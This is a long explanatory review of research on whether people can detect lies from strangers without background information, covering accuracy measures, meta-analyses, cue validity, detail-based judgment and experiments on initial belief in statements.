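# Can people detect deception in testimony from unfamiliar sources without background information?

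## What it means to detect deception, and how it is measured

Deception detection is the study of whether and how people can tell when someone is trying to mislead them. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and communication research, where participants in a typical experiment judge which statements by strangers are lies. Philosophers approach the same problem through testimony, meaning a statement that someone offers as true and that a hearer could believe just because the source says so. Much testimony comes from people the hearer has never met.

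In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, anonymous text messages in the United States warned that the president was about to order a national quarantine. Goforth reports in *Fake text messages floating around claim Trump will declare martial law* that many recipients said theirs came from random phone numbers. In the version that Funke (2020) examined in *Fact-checking a chain message about a national quarantine on iMessage, WhatsApp*, the writer cited "my aunt's friend", described as a government health official who had just met with the president. The message said the announcement would come "tomorrow", so recipients could not yet check whether it had been made.

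Pamela Chelin, an arts journalist in Los Angeles, got a similar message from a friend, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Coronavirus misinformation and hoax text messages are making the rounds* (2020). The friend had received it from another friend and believed it, "given who sent it to me". Chelin was suspicious because the syntax was jumbled and the sources were unnamed, and a quick look at Twitter confirmed that the message was fake. She had a stranger's words and knew nothing about the stranger's record, knowledge or motives. The question here is whether a person in that position can detect deception without a check like Twitter.

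### Deception, error and indifference

Chelin was right about the message, but she may not have caught anyone lying. Her friend believed what he forwarded, and the friend who sent it to him may have believed it too. Chelin assumed that somebody further up the chain had invented the story to cause panic. That is likely enough, though a garbled account of a real meeting could have produced much the same text.

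In most of this research, deception means an attempt to make someone believe what the source thinks is false. Chadwick and Stanyer (2021), in *Deception as a Bridging Concept*, reviewed thirty years of work across the social sciences and found that most accounts agree on two main elements, an intention and a false belief as its goal. Honest error lacks that intention, so Levine (2014) counts communication as honest when it has no deceptive purpose, even if it is inaccurate or leaves things out.

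A speaker can lie while saying something true, because lying depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators, so he tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Under the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though what he said was true.

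Psychologists tend to define deception by the attempt. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, cite a common definition, "a successful or unsuccessful deliberate attempt" to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. Philosophers often use "deceive" more narrowly, so that nobody has deceived you until you hold the false belief. Psychologists tend to avoid that usage because it would exclude any deception that the hearer saw through at once, which a study of detection needs to count. Lying is only one way to attempt deception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she went on a date with him last night.

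Some sources neither believe nor disbelieve what they say. Suppose Michael has no idea what state a bridge is in, but persuades Gertrude that it is safe, and it is not. Some philosophers widen the definition of deception to include him, since he made her believe something false that he did not himself believe. On the narrower definition he is indifferent to the truth, which is a different condition from lying and possibly a harder one to spot, since he is hiding no contrary belief about the bridge. (If he also lets Gertrude think that he has inspected it, he does deceive her about that.)

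To detect a deception, then, a hearer has to judge that the source does not believe the statement, and has to base that judgment on something that differs between lies and honest statements. Doubting a statement is much easier. A person who distrusts every text from an unknown number will distrust all the lies among them, but also the honest messages, such as a reminder from the dentist.

Detecting deception also differs from finding out that a claim is false. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, point out that a politician may believe a patently false claim, so a fact-checker can rightly mark it false without having found a lie. Conversely, Ibbieta's guards checked his statement, found it correct and missed the lie. The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to stock up on groceries, since a false warning is useless whether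 or not its source believed it. It matters more when the same source speaks again, and when working out what an experiment has measured.

### What a hearer can draw on

Anyone who hears a message can observe its delivery and wording. Researchers break these down into cues, which are observable features of behaviour or wording that may differ between lies and truths. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, restricts the term to things one can count or time, such as speech errors, glances away or the number of details in a story. Cues occur together, and listeners mostly react to the combination. A speaker's demeanour is the overall impression of honesty or dishonesty they give, which may be quite wrong.

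A cue helps only if it is diagnostic, meaning that it differs between lies and truths. Chelin's jumbled syntax may not be diagnostic, because a frightened official leaking real news might also write badly, and a message that has passed through twenty phones will be jumbled whatever its origin.

A hearer can also judge how well a statement fits with what they already know. The number of details in a story is a cue that can be counted, but whether those details make sense depends on their meaning and on who is listening. Levine gives the example of an article that reports 36% accuracy in a lie-detection experiment. Anyone can see that this score is poor, but it takes knowledge of the field to see that it is also very strange, at about three standard deviations below the usual result.

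The quarantine messages show that such knowledge can make a message either more or less convincing. One of them mentioned a plan to invoke the Stafford Act. The name meant little to readers who had never heard of the law, but those who knew from the news that the president had just used it may have found the message more convincing. As the Los Angeles Times explained, however, the act makes it easier for states to get emergency assistance and has nothing to do with confining people to their homes, so readers who also knew what it does had reason to doubt the message.

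Facts about the source are a separate kind of evidence: whether the person is in a position to know, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right or honest before. In the theory of "epistemic vigilance", which proposes that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, assessing these facts is called source vigilance. Chelin's friend relied on it, but he only knew something about the person who had forwarded the message, not the person who wrote it.

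Finally, a hearer can check a claim by searching, asking someone or waiting to see what happens. Few people seem to do so at the time. For *In their own words* (2023), Junger, Koning and colleagues asked a representative sample of Dutch adults about attempts to defraud them. Of the 958 who had seen through an attempt, 69% credited their knowledge of fraud, about 28% had noticed mistakes, and only 7.8% had looked for further information. These are people's own accounts, given afterwards, so the percentages may be inexact.

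Background information is what the hearer knows apart from the statement and its delivery: the facts of the case, what is normal in the situation, and the source's motive, competence or record. Without it, a hearer judging an unfamiliar source knows nothing about the source and has little to compare the statement with. The hearer still has some general knowledge of the world, and can notice when a story contradicts itself or describes something impossible. Checking the statement may be possible later, but it can't help with an immediate judgment. The hearer must otherwise rely on delivery and wording, or on wording alone in a text message.

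The hearer may also have a rough idea of how often people lie in general. Street argues that people with little diagnostic information make informed guesses that suit the setting. Such guesses can be sensible and often correct, but they do not distinguish a particular lie from a particular truth. The usual way of scoring these experiments can hide the difference between guessing well and detecting lies.

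### How to score a judge

In a hypothetical test, a judge reads 100 messages from strangers, 50 true and 50 lies, and decides whether each is true or a lie.

| | Judged true | Judged a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True messages | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Lies | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Truth accuracy is the share of true statements that the judge called true, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Lie accuracy is the share of lies that the judge called lies, here 20 out of 50, or 40%. Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right, here 55 out of 100, or 55%.

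That is close to the 54% average Bond and DePaulo (2006) reported in *Accuracy of deception judgments*. The judge also called 65 of the 100 messages true when only 50 were. This tendency to judge statements true more often than false, whether or not they are true, is called truth bias. It raises accuracy on true messages and lowers it on lies.

Someone who believes everything would get all 50 truths right and all 50 lies wrong on the same 100 messages, and so score 50%. That score depends on the base rate, which is the share of statements in a setting that are lies. If only 10 of the 100 messages were lies, this person would score 90% while still catching no lies. The first judge, who has a slight ability to tell truths from lies, would get 63 of the 90 truths and 4 of the 10 lies right, for a lower score of 67%.

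The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (truth accuracy × share of truths) + (lie accuracy × share of lies)

Levine and Hee Sun Park's model of deception experiments predicts that a truth-biased group's overall accuracy will rise in a straight line as the share of honest messages (the base rate) rises. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) varied the base rate in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, and found the straight-line effect in each. An overall accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate. Most experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths, which is convenient for scoring but probably unlike most of daily life.

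Signal detection theory, a standard framework for decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides a measure of how well a judge tells lies from truths, regardless of the judge's general readiness to believe. In this model, every message leaves the judge with some degree of suspicion. Lies arouse slightly more suspicion on average, but the ranges for lies and truths overlap heavily. The judge answers "lie" whenever the suspicion passes some threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for lies and the average for truths, measured in standard deviations. The judge's bias is the position of the threshold, which can move without changing d′.

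Wright and colleagues give the formula:

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. The judge in the table labeled 40% of the lies and 30% of the truths as lies. The two z values are about −0.25 and −0.52, so d′ is 0.27, which is small. A judge who labels the same share of lies and truths as lies has a d′ of zero, because the two terms cancel. This includes anyone who guesses at random, however trusting or suspicious they are. The formula is undefined for someone who believes everything, because both shares are exactly zero, but that person isn't distinguishing lies from truths either.

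Suppose the judge in the table becomes more suspicious and now calls half of the true messages lies, but gets no better at telling lies from truths. With d′ still at 0.27, lie accuracy rises from 40% to about 61%, while truth accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. With equal numbers of lies and truths, overall accuracy barely changes. Anyone shown only the lie accuracy would wrongly think the judge had become better at telling lies from truths.

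For this reason Sporer and Ulatowska (2021), in *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, ask researchers to report truth accuracy and lie accuracy separately and to state the proportion of lies whenever it is not half. They also worry about false accusations in places such as airports, where very few people are lying. In the table, when 50 of 100 messages are lies, the original judge makes 35 accusations and 20 of them are right. When only 10 are lies, the same judge makes 31 accusations, and 27 of those are against honest people.

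Studies of deception differ in what resources the hearer has, how many of the statements are lies, and whether anyone mentions lying. The last difference matters because, as Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a question about honesty brings deception to mind. Because of these differences, an experiment that scores instant judgments of strangers and a survey of lies that people eventually discovered can give very different answers without either being wrong.

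## Experiments in which people judge strangers with no other information

In the most common lie detection experiment, a judge gets a stranger's statement and almost nothing else. Researchers first collect statements from people called senders, some of whom they ask to lie. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, used 64 written alibis in which students described what they had been doing on campus for the past fifteen minutes. Half of the students told the truth. The others had just acted out the theft of an exam and pretended to have spent the time like any other student. One alibi mentions a cleaner with a cart, a notice about lockers and some butterflies put up for a light festival. A second group of people, the judges, read such alibis and rate how truthful they are. They can't question the student or check whether there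 was a light festival.

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* is a meta-analysis, or statistical synthesis, of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged the statements of 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed one 52-second message from each of 16 senders. The meta-analysis excludes studies in which the judges had special training, had aids such as a polygraph, or already knew the senders.

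On average, the judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, or 54% overall, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Half of the samples had accuracy between 50% and 58%, and the full range was 31% to 73%. The extreme scores came from samples with few judgments, as one would expect if they were due to chance. In the largest sample, with 10,304 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%. Some researchers have reported detection rates of about 70%, which Bond and DePaulo think are most likely due to random variation.

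Studies differ much more in how suspicious the judges are. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −.53).

Bond and DePaulo also expressed people's ability to detect lies as a standardized difference, d, of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This measure divides the gap between judgments of truths and judgments of lies by the spread among judges. Because the judges were fairly alike, even a small gap produces a medium-sized effect. The result is good evidence that people can detect deception to some degree, but someone judging a single message will still be wrong almost half the time.

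### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

The two accuracy rates give a d′ of about 0.2, since z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 + 0.28. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for 207 samples and got a mean of 0.24. The average lie therefore seems only slightly more suspicious than the average truth.

Putting the same rates into Park and Levine's straight-line model gives:

overall accuracy = 0.47 + 0.14 × share of statements that are true

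Accuracy can therefore range from 47%, if everyone is lying, to 61%, if nobody is. In the three experiments in which Levine and colleagues varied the proportion of true statements, accuracy rose linearly with that proportion, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine and Serota reanalyze Bond and DePaulo's data and consider what follows from the fact that nearly all experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths.

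Suppose a person with average ability judges 1,000 statements from strangers, and 10% of the statements are lies.

| | Judged true | Judged a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 549 | 351 | 900 |
| Lies | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Total | 602 | 398 | 1,000 |

Overall accuracy is about 60%, higher than in the laboratory. But only 47 of the 398 verdicts of "lie" are right, or about 12%. Since 10% of all the statements are lies, a statement judged to be a lie is about two percentage points more likely to be one than a statement picked at random. Verdicts of "true" are right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for assuming that every statement is true.

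By Bayes' theorem, a verdict of "lie" multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by the share of lies the judge detects divided by the share of truths the judge disbelieves. For an average judge this ratio is 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2, so the verdict raises the odds by about a fifth, whatever they were beforehand.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally suspicious in every setting, but people probably become warier where they expect more lies. As Bond and DePaulo point out, liars have intuitions about this too, and those who can choose where to lie should choose places where people are trusting.

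### Silent video, sound and text

A text message comes without a face or a voice, but seeing a face helps people little in detecting lies. Judges who saw only silent video scored 50.5%, practically chance. They scored 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both sound and picture.

Bond and DePaulo also found ten comparisons in which some judges watched silent video and others read a transcript of the same statements. The readers were more accurate, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of judges who heard the speaker, with or without video. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the popular image of a liar is mostly visual, someone who fidgets and looks away, and that judges watching silent video have little else to rely on, whereas readers have to think about what the person said.

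So the recipient of a text probably loses little by not seeing the sender. But there were only ten comparisons, and a transcript records speech, including its hesitations, while the writer of a message can revise it before sending. In experiments that varied how much time senders had to prepare, judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the sender had planned the statement, so a composed text may be a little harder to judge than a transcript.

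### Professionals, talented individuals and confident judges

Bond and DePaulo's data include 2,842 people who encounter lies at work, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In 20 comparisons in which these professionals and other people judged the same messages, the professionals were no more accurate. Across the whole literature, they were somewhat more suspicious, calling 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for other people.

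In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo examined whether the averages hide a few people with a rare talent for detecting lies. They found that individuals barely differed in this ability, as Hartwig and Bond noted in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011).

People who feel sure of their judgments are not noticeably more accurate. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of .04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. Confident judges tended to believe more of what they heard, whether or not it was true. Judges were also slightly more confident when the message was true, a sign of some sensitivity to the difference between truths and lies.

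In 21 comparisons, judges who had been exposed to a sender before the test were slightly more accurate (55.9%) than those who had not (52.3%). In controlled experiments, people who talked with the sender were no better at detecting lies than people who watched the conversation, but they were more inclined to think the sender honest.

### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People have firm ideas about how liars behave. In a survey of 58 countries by the Global Deception Research Team (2006), the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars' gaze gives them away. Levine (2018) describes an industry that sells training in reading such signs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a program that taught airport security staff to screen passengers for 92 cues.

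In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues to lying and found that most had little or no relation to it. Liars did not look away more than honest people, and they did not reliably fidget, blush or stumble over their words. They did speak for a shorter time, with fewer details and in a slightly higher voice, and their stories were somewhat less plausible. Even these differences were mostly small. Verschuere and colleagues cite a median difference of 0.10 standard deviations across 88 cues. On a cue with that difference, the scores of liars and truth-tellers overlap by about 96%.

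Two explanations of poor lie detection fit these findings. People may look for the wrong cues, in which case teaching them the right ones should help a great deal. Or liars and truth-tellers may differ very little, so that knowing the right cues would make a judge only slightly more accurate.

Hartwig and Bond separated the two with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. Here, the judge has to infer whether a sender is lying from cues that may be related to it. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with actual lying, and a utilization, which is its correlation with judgments of lying. The number of details in a statement has a validity of −.20 and a utilization of −.37. Both are negative, so statements with fewer details are more often lies, and judges more often take them for lies.

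Leaving out a term for whatever the researchers did not measure, the model splits accuracy into three parts:

accuracy ≈ (how well cues predict lying) × (how well the judge's use of cues matches their validity) × (how consistently the judge uses them)

Each part is a correlation, so none can be larger than 1. If the cues together correlate with lying at 0.3, even a judge who weights them perfectly and consistently can't exceed 0.3. If the cues are strong and the judge still performs badly, one of the other two parts must be low.

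Hartwig and Bond found that the cues that went with judgments of deception closely matched the cues that went with actual deception, with correlations of .59 in one analysis and .72 in another. People often mention eye contact when they talk about detecting lies, but it correlated only −.15 with their verdicts, so their accounts of how they detect lies seem unreliable. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that accuracy is low mainly because the cues are weak.

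The strongest predictors of disbelief, however, were judges' impressions of the sender. Judges tended to disbelieve senders who seemed incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49), but it is hard to say exactly what senders do to give these impressions.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested what people know about cues to deception without asking them. Participants rewrote true personal stories to sound false, or invented ones to sound true, while keeping the meaning. A computer program trained to distinguish true stories from invented ones scored each attempt. Participants changed the program's classification about half the time in either direction, and analysis of their edits suggested that they were deliberately adding or removing cues to deception. This fits Hartwig and Bond's view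 that people know more than they can explain. But participants had up to ten attempts and saw the program's score after each, so some may have learned what worked during the task.

Weak cues may not fully explain people's low accuracy. In another meta-analysis, published in 2014, Hartwig and Bond found that combining cues statistically can separate lies from truths with about 70% accuracy. Pfründer and colleagues cite a recent synthesis of 3,653 machine-learning programs, which averaged 74.4%. If statements contain enough information for 70% accuracy, people who are right 54% of the time are leaving much of it unused.

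Part of the gap may arise because people weigh the same cue inconsistently, while a formula weighs it the same way every time. Researchers also fit the formula to statements from the same setting that they already know to be true or false, so it can pick up whatever distinguishes lies there. Someone judging a message from a stranger has no such examples. A rate of 70% is better thought of as what a person could achieve after studying many labeled examples than as what an attentive person could do without them.

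### People who look honest

Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, had a habit of never breaking eye contact. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) mention this habit in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* as part of the charisma that won over patients, journalists and investors before Holmes was convicted of fraud.

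How honest people seem varies greatly from person to person. In Levine's research, nearly everyone believes some senders, while other senders provoke suspicion, and these impressions hold across audiences and even cultures. Levine and colleagues identified 11 indicators that together make a person seem honest, but this impression has little to do with whether the person is telling the truth.

Judging people by their demeanour can keep accuracy near chance. Suppose that half of all senders look honest and half look shifty, that half of each group are lying, and that judges go entirely by looks. They will be right about honest-looking truth-tellers and shifty-looking liars, but wrong about honest-looking liars and shifty-looking truth-tellers. They will score 50%, even though they all agree about every sender. So if five friends all find a stranger convincing, that may be no better evidence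 than if one does.

### Judging by detail alone

If most cues are worthless and people combine them inconsistently, it might help to use only the best one. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in nine studies. Some judges rated how truthful a statement was, using any cues they liked. Others rated only how detailed it was, or how many verifiable details it contained, such as a card payment or a named witness. In the first four studies, nobody told the second group that the experiment was about lying.

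In the second and third studies, which had 338 participants in total, ratings of truthfulness were practically the same for lies and honest alibis, but ratings of detail differed by about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers also averaged everyone's ratings of each alibi and classified the alibis in each study using a cutoff chosen from the other. They classified 65% to 67% correctly using ratings of detail, 69% to 70% using verifiability, and 50% to 52% using truthfulness. These percentages are for the averaged ratings of a group, and a single reader would probably do worse.

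In the sixth study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, rated the detail in their answers from 0 to 10, and judged anyone who scored at least 6 to be truthful. They classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies correctly, or 79% overall. This is far above 54%, but the sample was small. Even at these rates, if only 10% of people were lying, about 45% of those judged to be lying would be lying.

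Two further studies compared judges who used only detail with judges who rated detail and three other cues before deciding. Accuracy was 58.9% with detail alone and 54.3% with four cues in the first study, and 66.4% and 59.1% in the second, where the judges had an explicit decision rule. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 participants. Judges who used detail alone reached 67% with the explicit rule, close to the 64.2% for judges who used four cues. Without the rule, detail alone reached 62.4%, so the advantage disappeared. The replication supports the high accuracy more than it supports the claim that one cue beats several.

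Judging by detail also works when judges can see the sender, though misleading behaviour can weaken it. In three experiments by Lob and colleagues, people who judged by detail were more accurate than people who judged freely, and were no worse with video than with text. But when the videos showed honest people looking away and liars looking steadily into the camera, those judging by detail lost some of their advantage because they could not completely ignore this behaviour.

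These results only partly contradict the view that cues are weak, because the researchers chose statements in which detail is a strong cue. Honest students could describe a walk they remembered, while liars had to make one up. In the German interviews that Verschuere and colleagues used for their fourth study, trained coders counted an average of 38 details in the honest accounts and 26 in the false ones. A reader who attends to such a large difference should do well. The truth-tellers were also able and willing to give details, and the liars had no special reason to pad their stories. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that liars with more at stake would add details to seem credible.

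The rule also needs a cutoff, and 6 out of 10 is not right for every kind of statement. A two-line text from an honest stranger would fall below that cutoff. To know how much detail to expect, a judge has to know what honest statements of that kind usually look like, which is background information.

### When there is only text

Many messages from strangers make a claim about the world, as the quarantine messages did, rather than describe something the writer did. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) studied this kind of writing by asking people to write persuasively on matters such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps, and to report their own beliefs. They counted a text as deceptive if it argued against the writer's belief, whether or not its claim was true.

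In the first version of the experiment, participants reported their beliefs only after writing. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, so participants in the later versions, one in German and one in English, reported their beliefs before and after writing.

Across all three collections of texts, the linguistic cues that earlier researchers had proposed, such as shorter sentences, fewer words like "I" and more hedging, had negligible correlations with deception. In older collections by other researchers, some cues correlated weakly with deception, but they differed from one collection to another. Computer models did well on several older collections but performed near chance on the new ones. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that the earlier successes came largely from quirks in how researchers had gathered the texts. For example, if the honest hotel reviews in a collection come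 from a website and the false ones from paid volunteers, a program may learn to distinguish website users from volunteers.

These results do not refute the work on detail. A belief about camels involves no remembered event, so an honest writer has no sights or times to recall. Writing a persuasive paragraph on request is also a mild form of deception. The study measured cues and software performance but did not test human readers, though if lies and honest statements hardly differ in wording, it is difficult to see how readers could use wording to tell them apart. These results are probably a better guide to unsigned messages about public affairs than the alibi experiments are.

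A liar can try to remove whatever cues a text contains. In the rewriting experiment by Pfründer and colleagues, a language model, Llama 3.3, did the same task as the human participants. It was very poor at making true stories sound false, but when it rewrote invented stories, the program nearly always classified them as true. The researchers did not test whether the rewritten versions would also fool human readers, but a stranger no longer needs much writing skill to make a false story read like a true one.

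### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Students who lie about a walk on campus have little to lose, and critics such as the psychologist Paul Ekman have long argued that serious lies involve strong emotions that are hard to hide. If so, the standard experiment would make people look worse at detecting lies than they are.

Bond and DePaulo tested part of this objection by comparing senders who had some incentive to be believed with senders who had none. In the 20 studies that varied the incentive directly, lies by motivated senders were slightly easier to tell from truths (a difference of 0.17 standard deviations). Across the whole literature, accuracy was nearly the same for motivated senders (53.9%) and the others (53.4%).

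Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people looked. In silent video, judges believed 54% of the messages from unmotivated senders but only 47% of those from motivated ones. There was no such drop in sound recordings. Bond and DePaulo explain this by the fear of being disbelieved, which can make anyone with a lot at stake, honest or not, resemble the popular idea of a liar. High stakes may therefore lead judges to make more accusations without much improving their accuracy.

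Liars in experiments have less at stake than someone facing a murder charge. Researchers have also studied lies by murderers and lies during criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy rates for high-stakes lies stay within a few points of 50%. Such material is scarce because researchers can seldom establish for certain who was lying, so very serious stakes could still have a larger effect, though the existing evidence gives little reason to expect one. The low stakes of the laboratory may be fairly realistic for anonymous messages, since someone who sends a false warning from an unknown number risks very little.

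Bond and DePaulo have a different reservation about these experiments. Researchers assign people to lie, including people who would rarely choose to, so judges can't use a speaker's usual honesty as a guide. Researchers also hide what each speaker stands to gain and require an immediate answer. In ordinary life, a listener may know that an expert witness is being paid, or may find a receipt a month later that contradicts what they were told.

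## Experiments on whether people believe a statement before they assess it

Judges with almost no information believe more than half of what strangers tell them. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested an explanation taken from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. On this view, a person can't understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment, and rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. René Descartes had held the more intuitive view that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it.

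Gilbert and colleagues explain the difference with a library that has far more non-fiction than fiction. One librarian puts a red tag on every novel and a blue tag on every work of non-fiction, so a book with no tag is one that nobody has read yet. Another librarian tags only the novels, which saves a lot of work but makes a new novel look like non-fiction until somebody reads it. Once both librarians have finished, they classify every book the same way. An observer can find out which system a library uses only by interrupting the librarian before a new book gets its tag.

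### The experiment with invented Hopi words

Thirty-five students thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed them 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The words were invented so that nobody could use prior knowledge to judge the sentences. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds, or the screen stayed blank. On some trials a tone sounded just after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

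If people believe a sentence as soon as they understand it, the tone should interrupt them while they are changing "true" to "false", and they should later remember some false sentences as true. The tone should not affect memory for true sentences, which need no such change. If Descartes was right, the tone should affect memory for true and false sentences alike.

| Sentence and answer | No tone | Tone |
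|---|---|---|
| True sentence, answered "true" | 55% | 58% |
| True sentence, answered "false" | 22% | 17% |
| False sentence, answered "false" | 55% | 35% |
| False sentence, answered "true" | 21% | 33% |

The results fit Spinoza's view, but the evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Each student saw only two false sentences followed by a tone. Correct answers for false sentences fell by 20 percentage points, but the error the theory predicts, answering "true", rose by only 12 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .067).

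Gilbert and colleagues also checked whether students were guessing "true" when they couldn't remember. When students wrongly thought they had seen a new sentence before, they called it false more often than true. If students had been unsure about the interrupted sentences, they might also have answered questions about them more slowly, but they did not.

In a second experiment, women watched videos of smiling men and learned either before or after each smile whether the man was really happy. When a tone distracted them, the share of false smiles they remembered correctly fell from 65% to 35%, but their memory of the genuine ones did not get worse. Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no detectable difference, which suggests that a warning can't stop people from initially believing what they see. But this comparison included 18 women, each of whom saw one interrupted false smile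 with a warning and one without.

The experimenters told participants which statements were false, so participants did not have to detect lies themselves. If Gilbert's theory is right, though, a busy or distracted person will tend to believe whatever a stranger says, because they do not go on to reject it.

### Statements that people can do something with

Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you nothing about what a twyrin is. You may only be able to remember it as "a twyrin is a doctor" with a mental note that this is false, and a distraction can easily disrupt the note. Learning that someone does not own a television, by contrast, suggests something about the person.

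Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this idea with 20 students, who read statements about people in photographs. Each statement was labeled true or false. Some statements, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", are uninformative when false. Interruption again led students to remember these false statements as true, but it had no such effect on statements that are informative when false.

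In another experiment, 16 students read a statement such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best" and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. People recognize a word faster when a related idea is already on their mind, so anyone who believes this statement should be quick to recognize "optimist". Students took 626 milliseconds on average to recognize such words when they knew the statement was true, and 721 when they knew it was false. When they did not yet know, they took 698, much closer to the time for false statements. So they don't seem to have treated a statement as true just because they had understood it. The sample was small, and the students knew they would often find out later whether the statement was true, which gave them a reason to wait. Still, reading a statement without knowing whether it is true is more like getting a text from a stranger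 than reading a statement labeled true or false is.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann argue in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that invented words and imaginary animals are a special case, because people usually know something relevant to what they hear. In their experiments, people who had relevant knowledge rejected false statements efficiently, even when distracted. False statements also interfered with positive responses in a task that had nothing to do with meaning, which suggests that people notice falsehoods without trying.

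This limits Gilbert's theory, but it is only partly reassuring about testimony from strangers. Someone who reads that the president will use the Stafford Act to confine people to their homes may know enough to object, but someone who reads that somebody's aunt's friend attended a meeting has about as little relevant knowledge as the students learning Hopi did.

### Plausibility, memory and guessing

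Even a claim on an unfamiliar subject can seem likely or unlikely. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. When the statements were plausible, participants correctly identified more of the true ones than of the false ones. When they were implausible, the difference was smaller and reversed. The researchers concluded that people may initially take implausible statements to be false, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people always believe a statement before they assess it.

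Plausibility might only affect what people guess once they have forgotten whether a statement was true. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, separated memory from guessing in an experiment with 328 people and no distraction. Participants read statements such as "In France, you can marry a dead person", which is implausible but true, and "Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers", which is plausible but false. After each statement, they saw "true", "false" or a question mark. In a later test, they reported whether they had seen each statement and which label it had. A statistical model estimated how often they remembered the statement, remembered the label or guessed.

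When participants recognized a statement and guessed whether it had been labeled "true" or "false", they chose "true" 54% of the time for plausible statements and 29% of the time for implausible ones. But they remembered labels better when the labels were surprising. For implausible statements, they remembered the label "true" an estimated 77% of the time and "false" 62%.

Ford and Nadarevic concluded that the plausibility effect mostly comes from guessing. The effect was not significant on the measure they had planned to use (p = .135), and appeared only when they switched to the measure Vorms and colleagues used. The experiment doesn't directly test Gilbert's theory, because nobody was distracted. But it does show that a memory test can't easily reveal what people believed when they first read something, because they fill gaps in their memory with whatever seems likely.

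### Using information that one knows to be false

People can also be influenced by a statement they know is false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, had 74 students listen to two crime reports, which a man and a woman took turns reading. The students knew that one of the speakers was giving false information from unrelated cases. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Half the students also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened.

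The students judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made the crime sound worse. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations without the counting task and 0.48 with it, so the false statements affected judgments even without distraction. Students also misremembered false statements as true more often than they misremembered true statements as false. Both results held up in a later experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements, so the students weren't just assuming that most statements were true.

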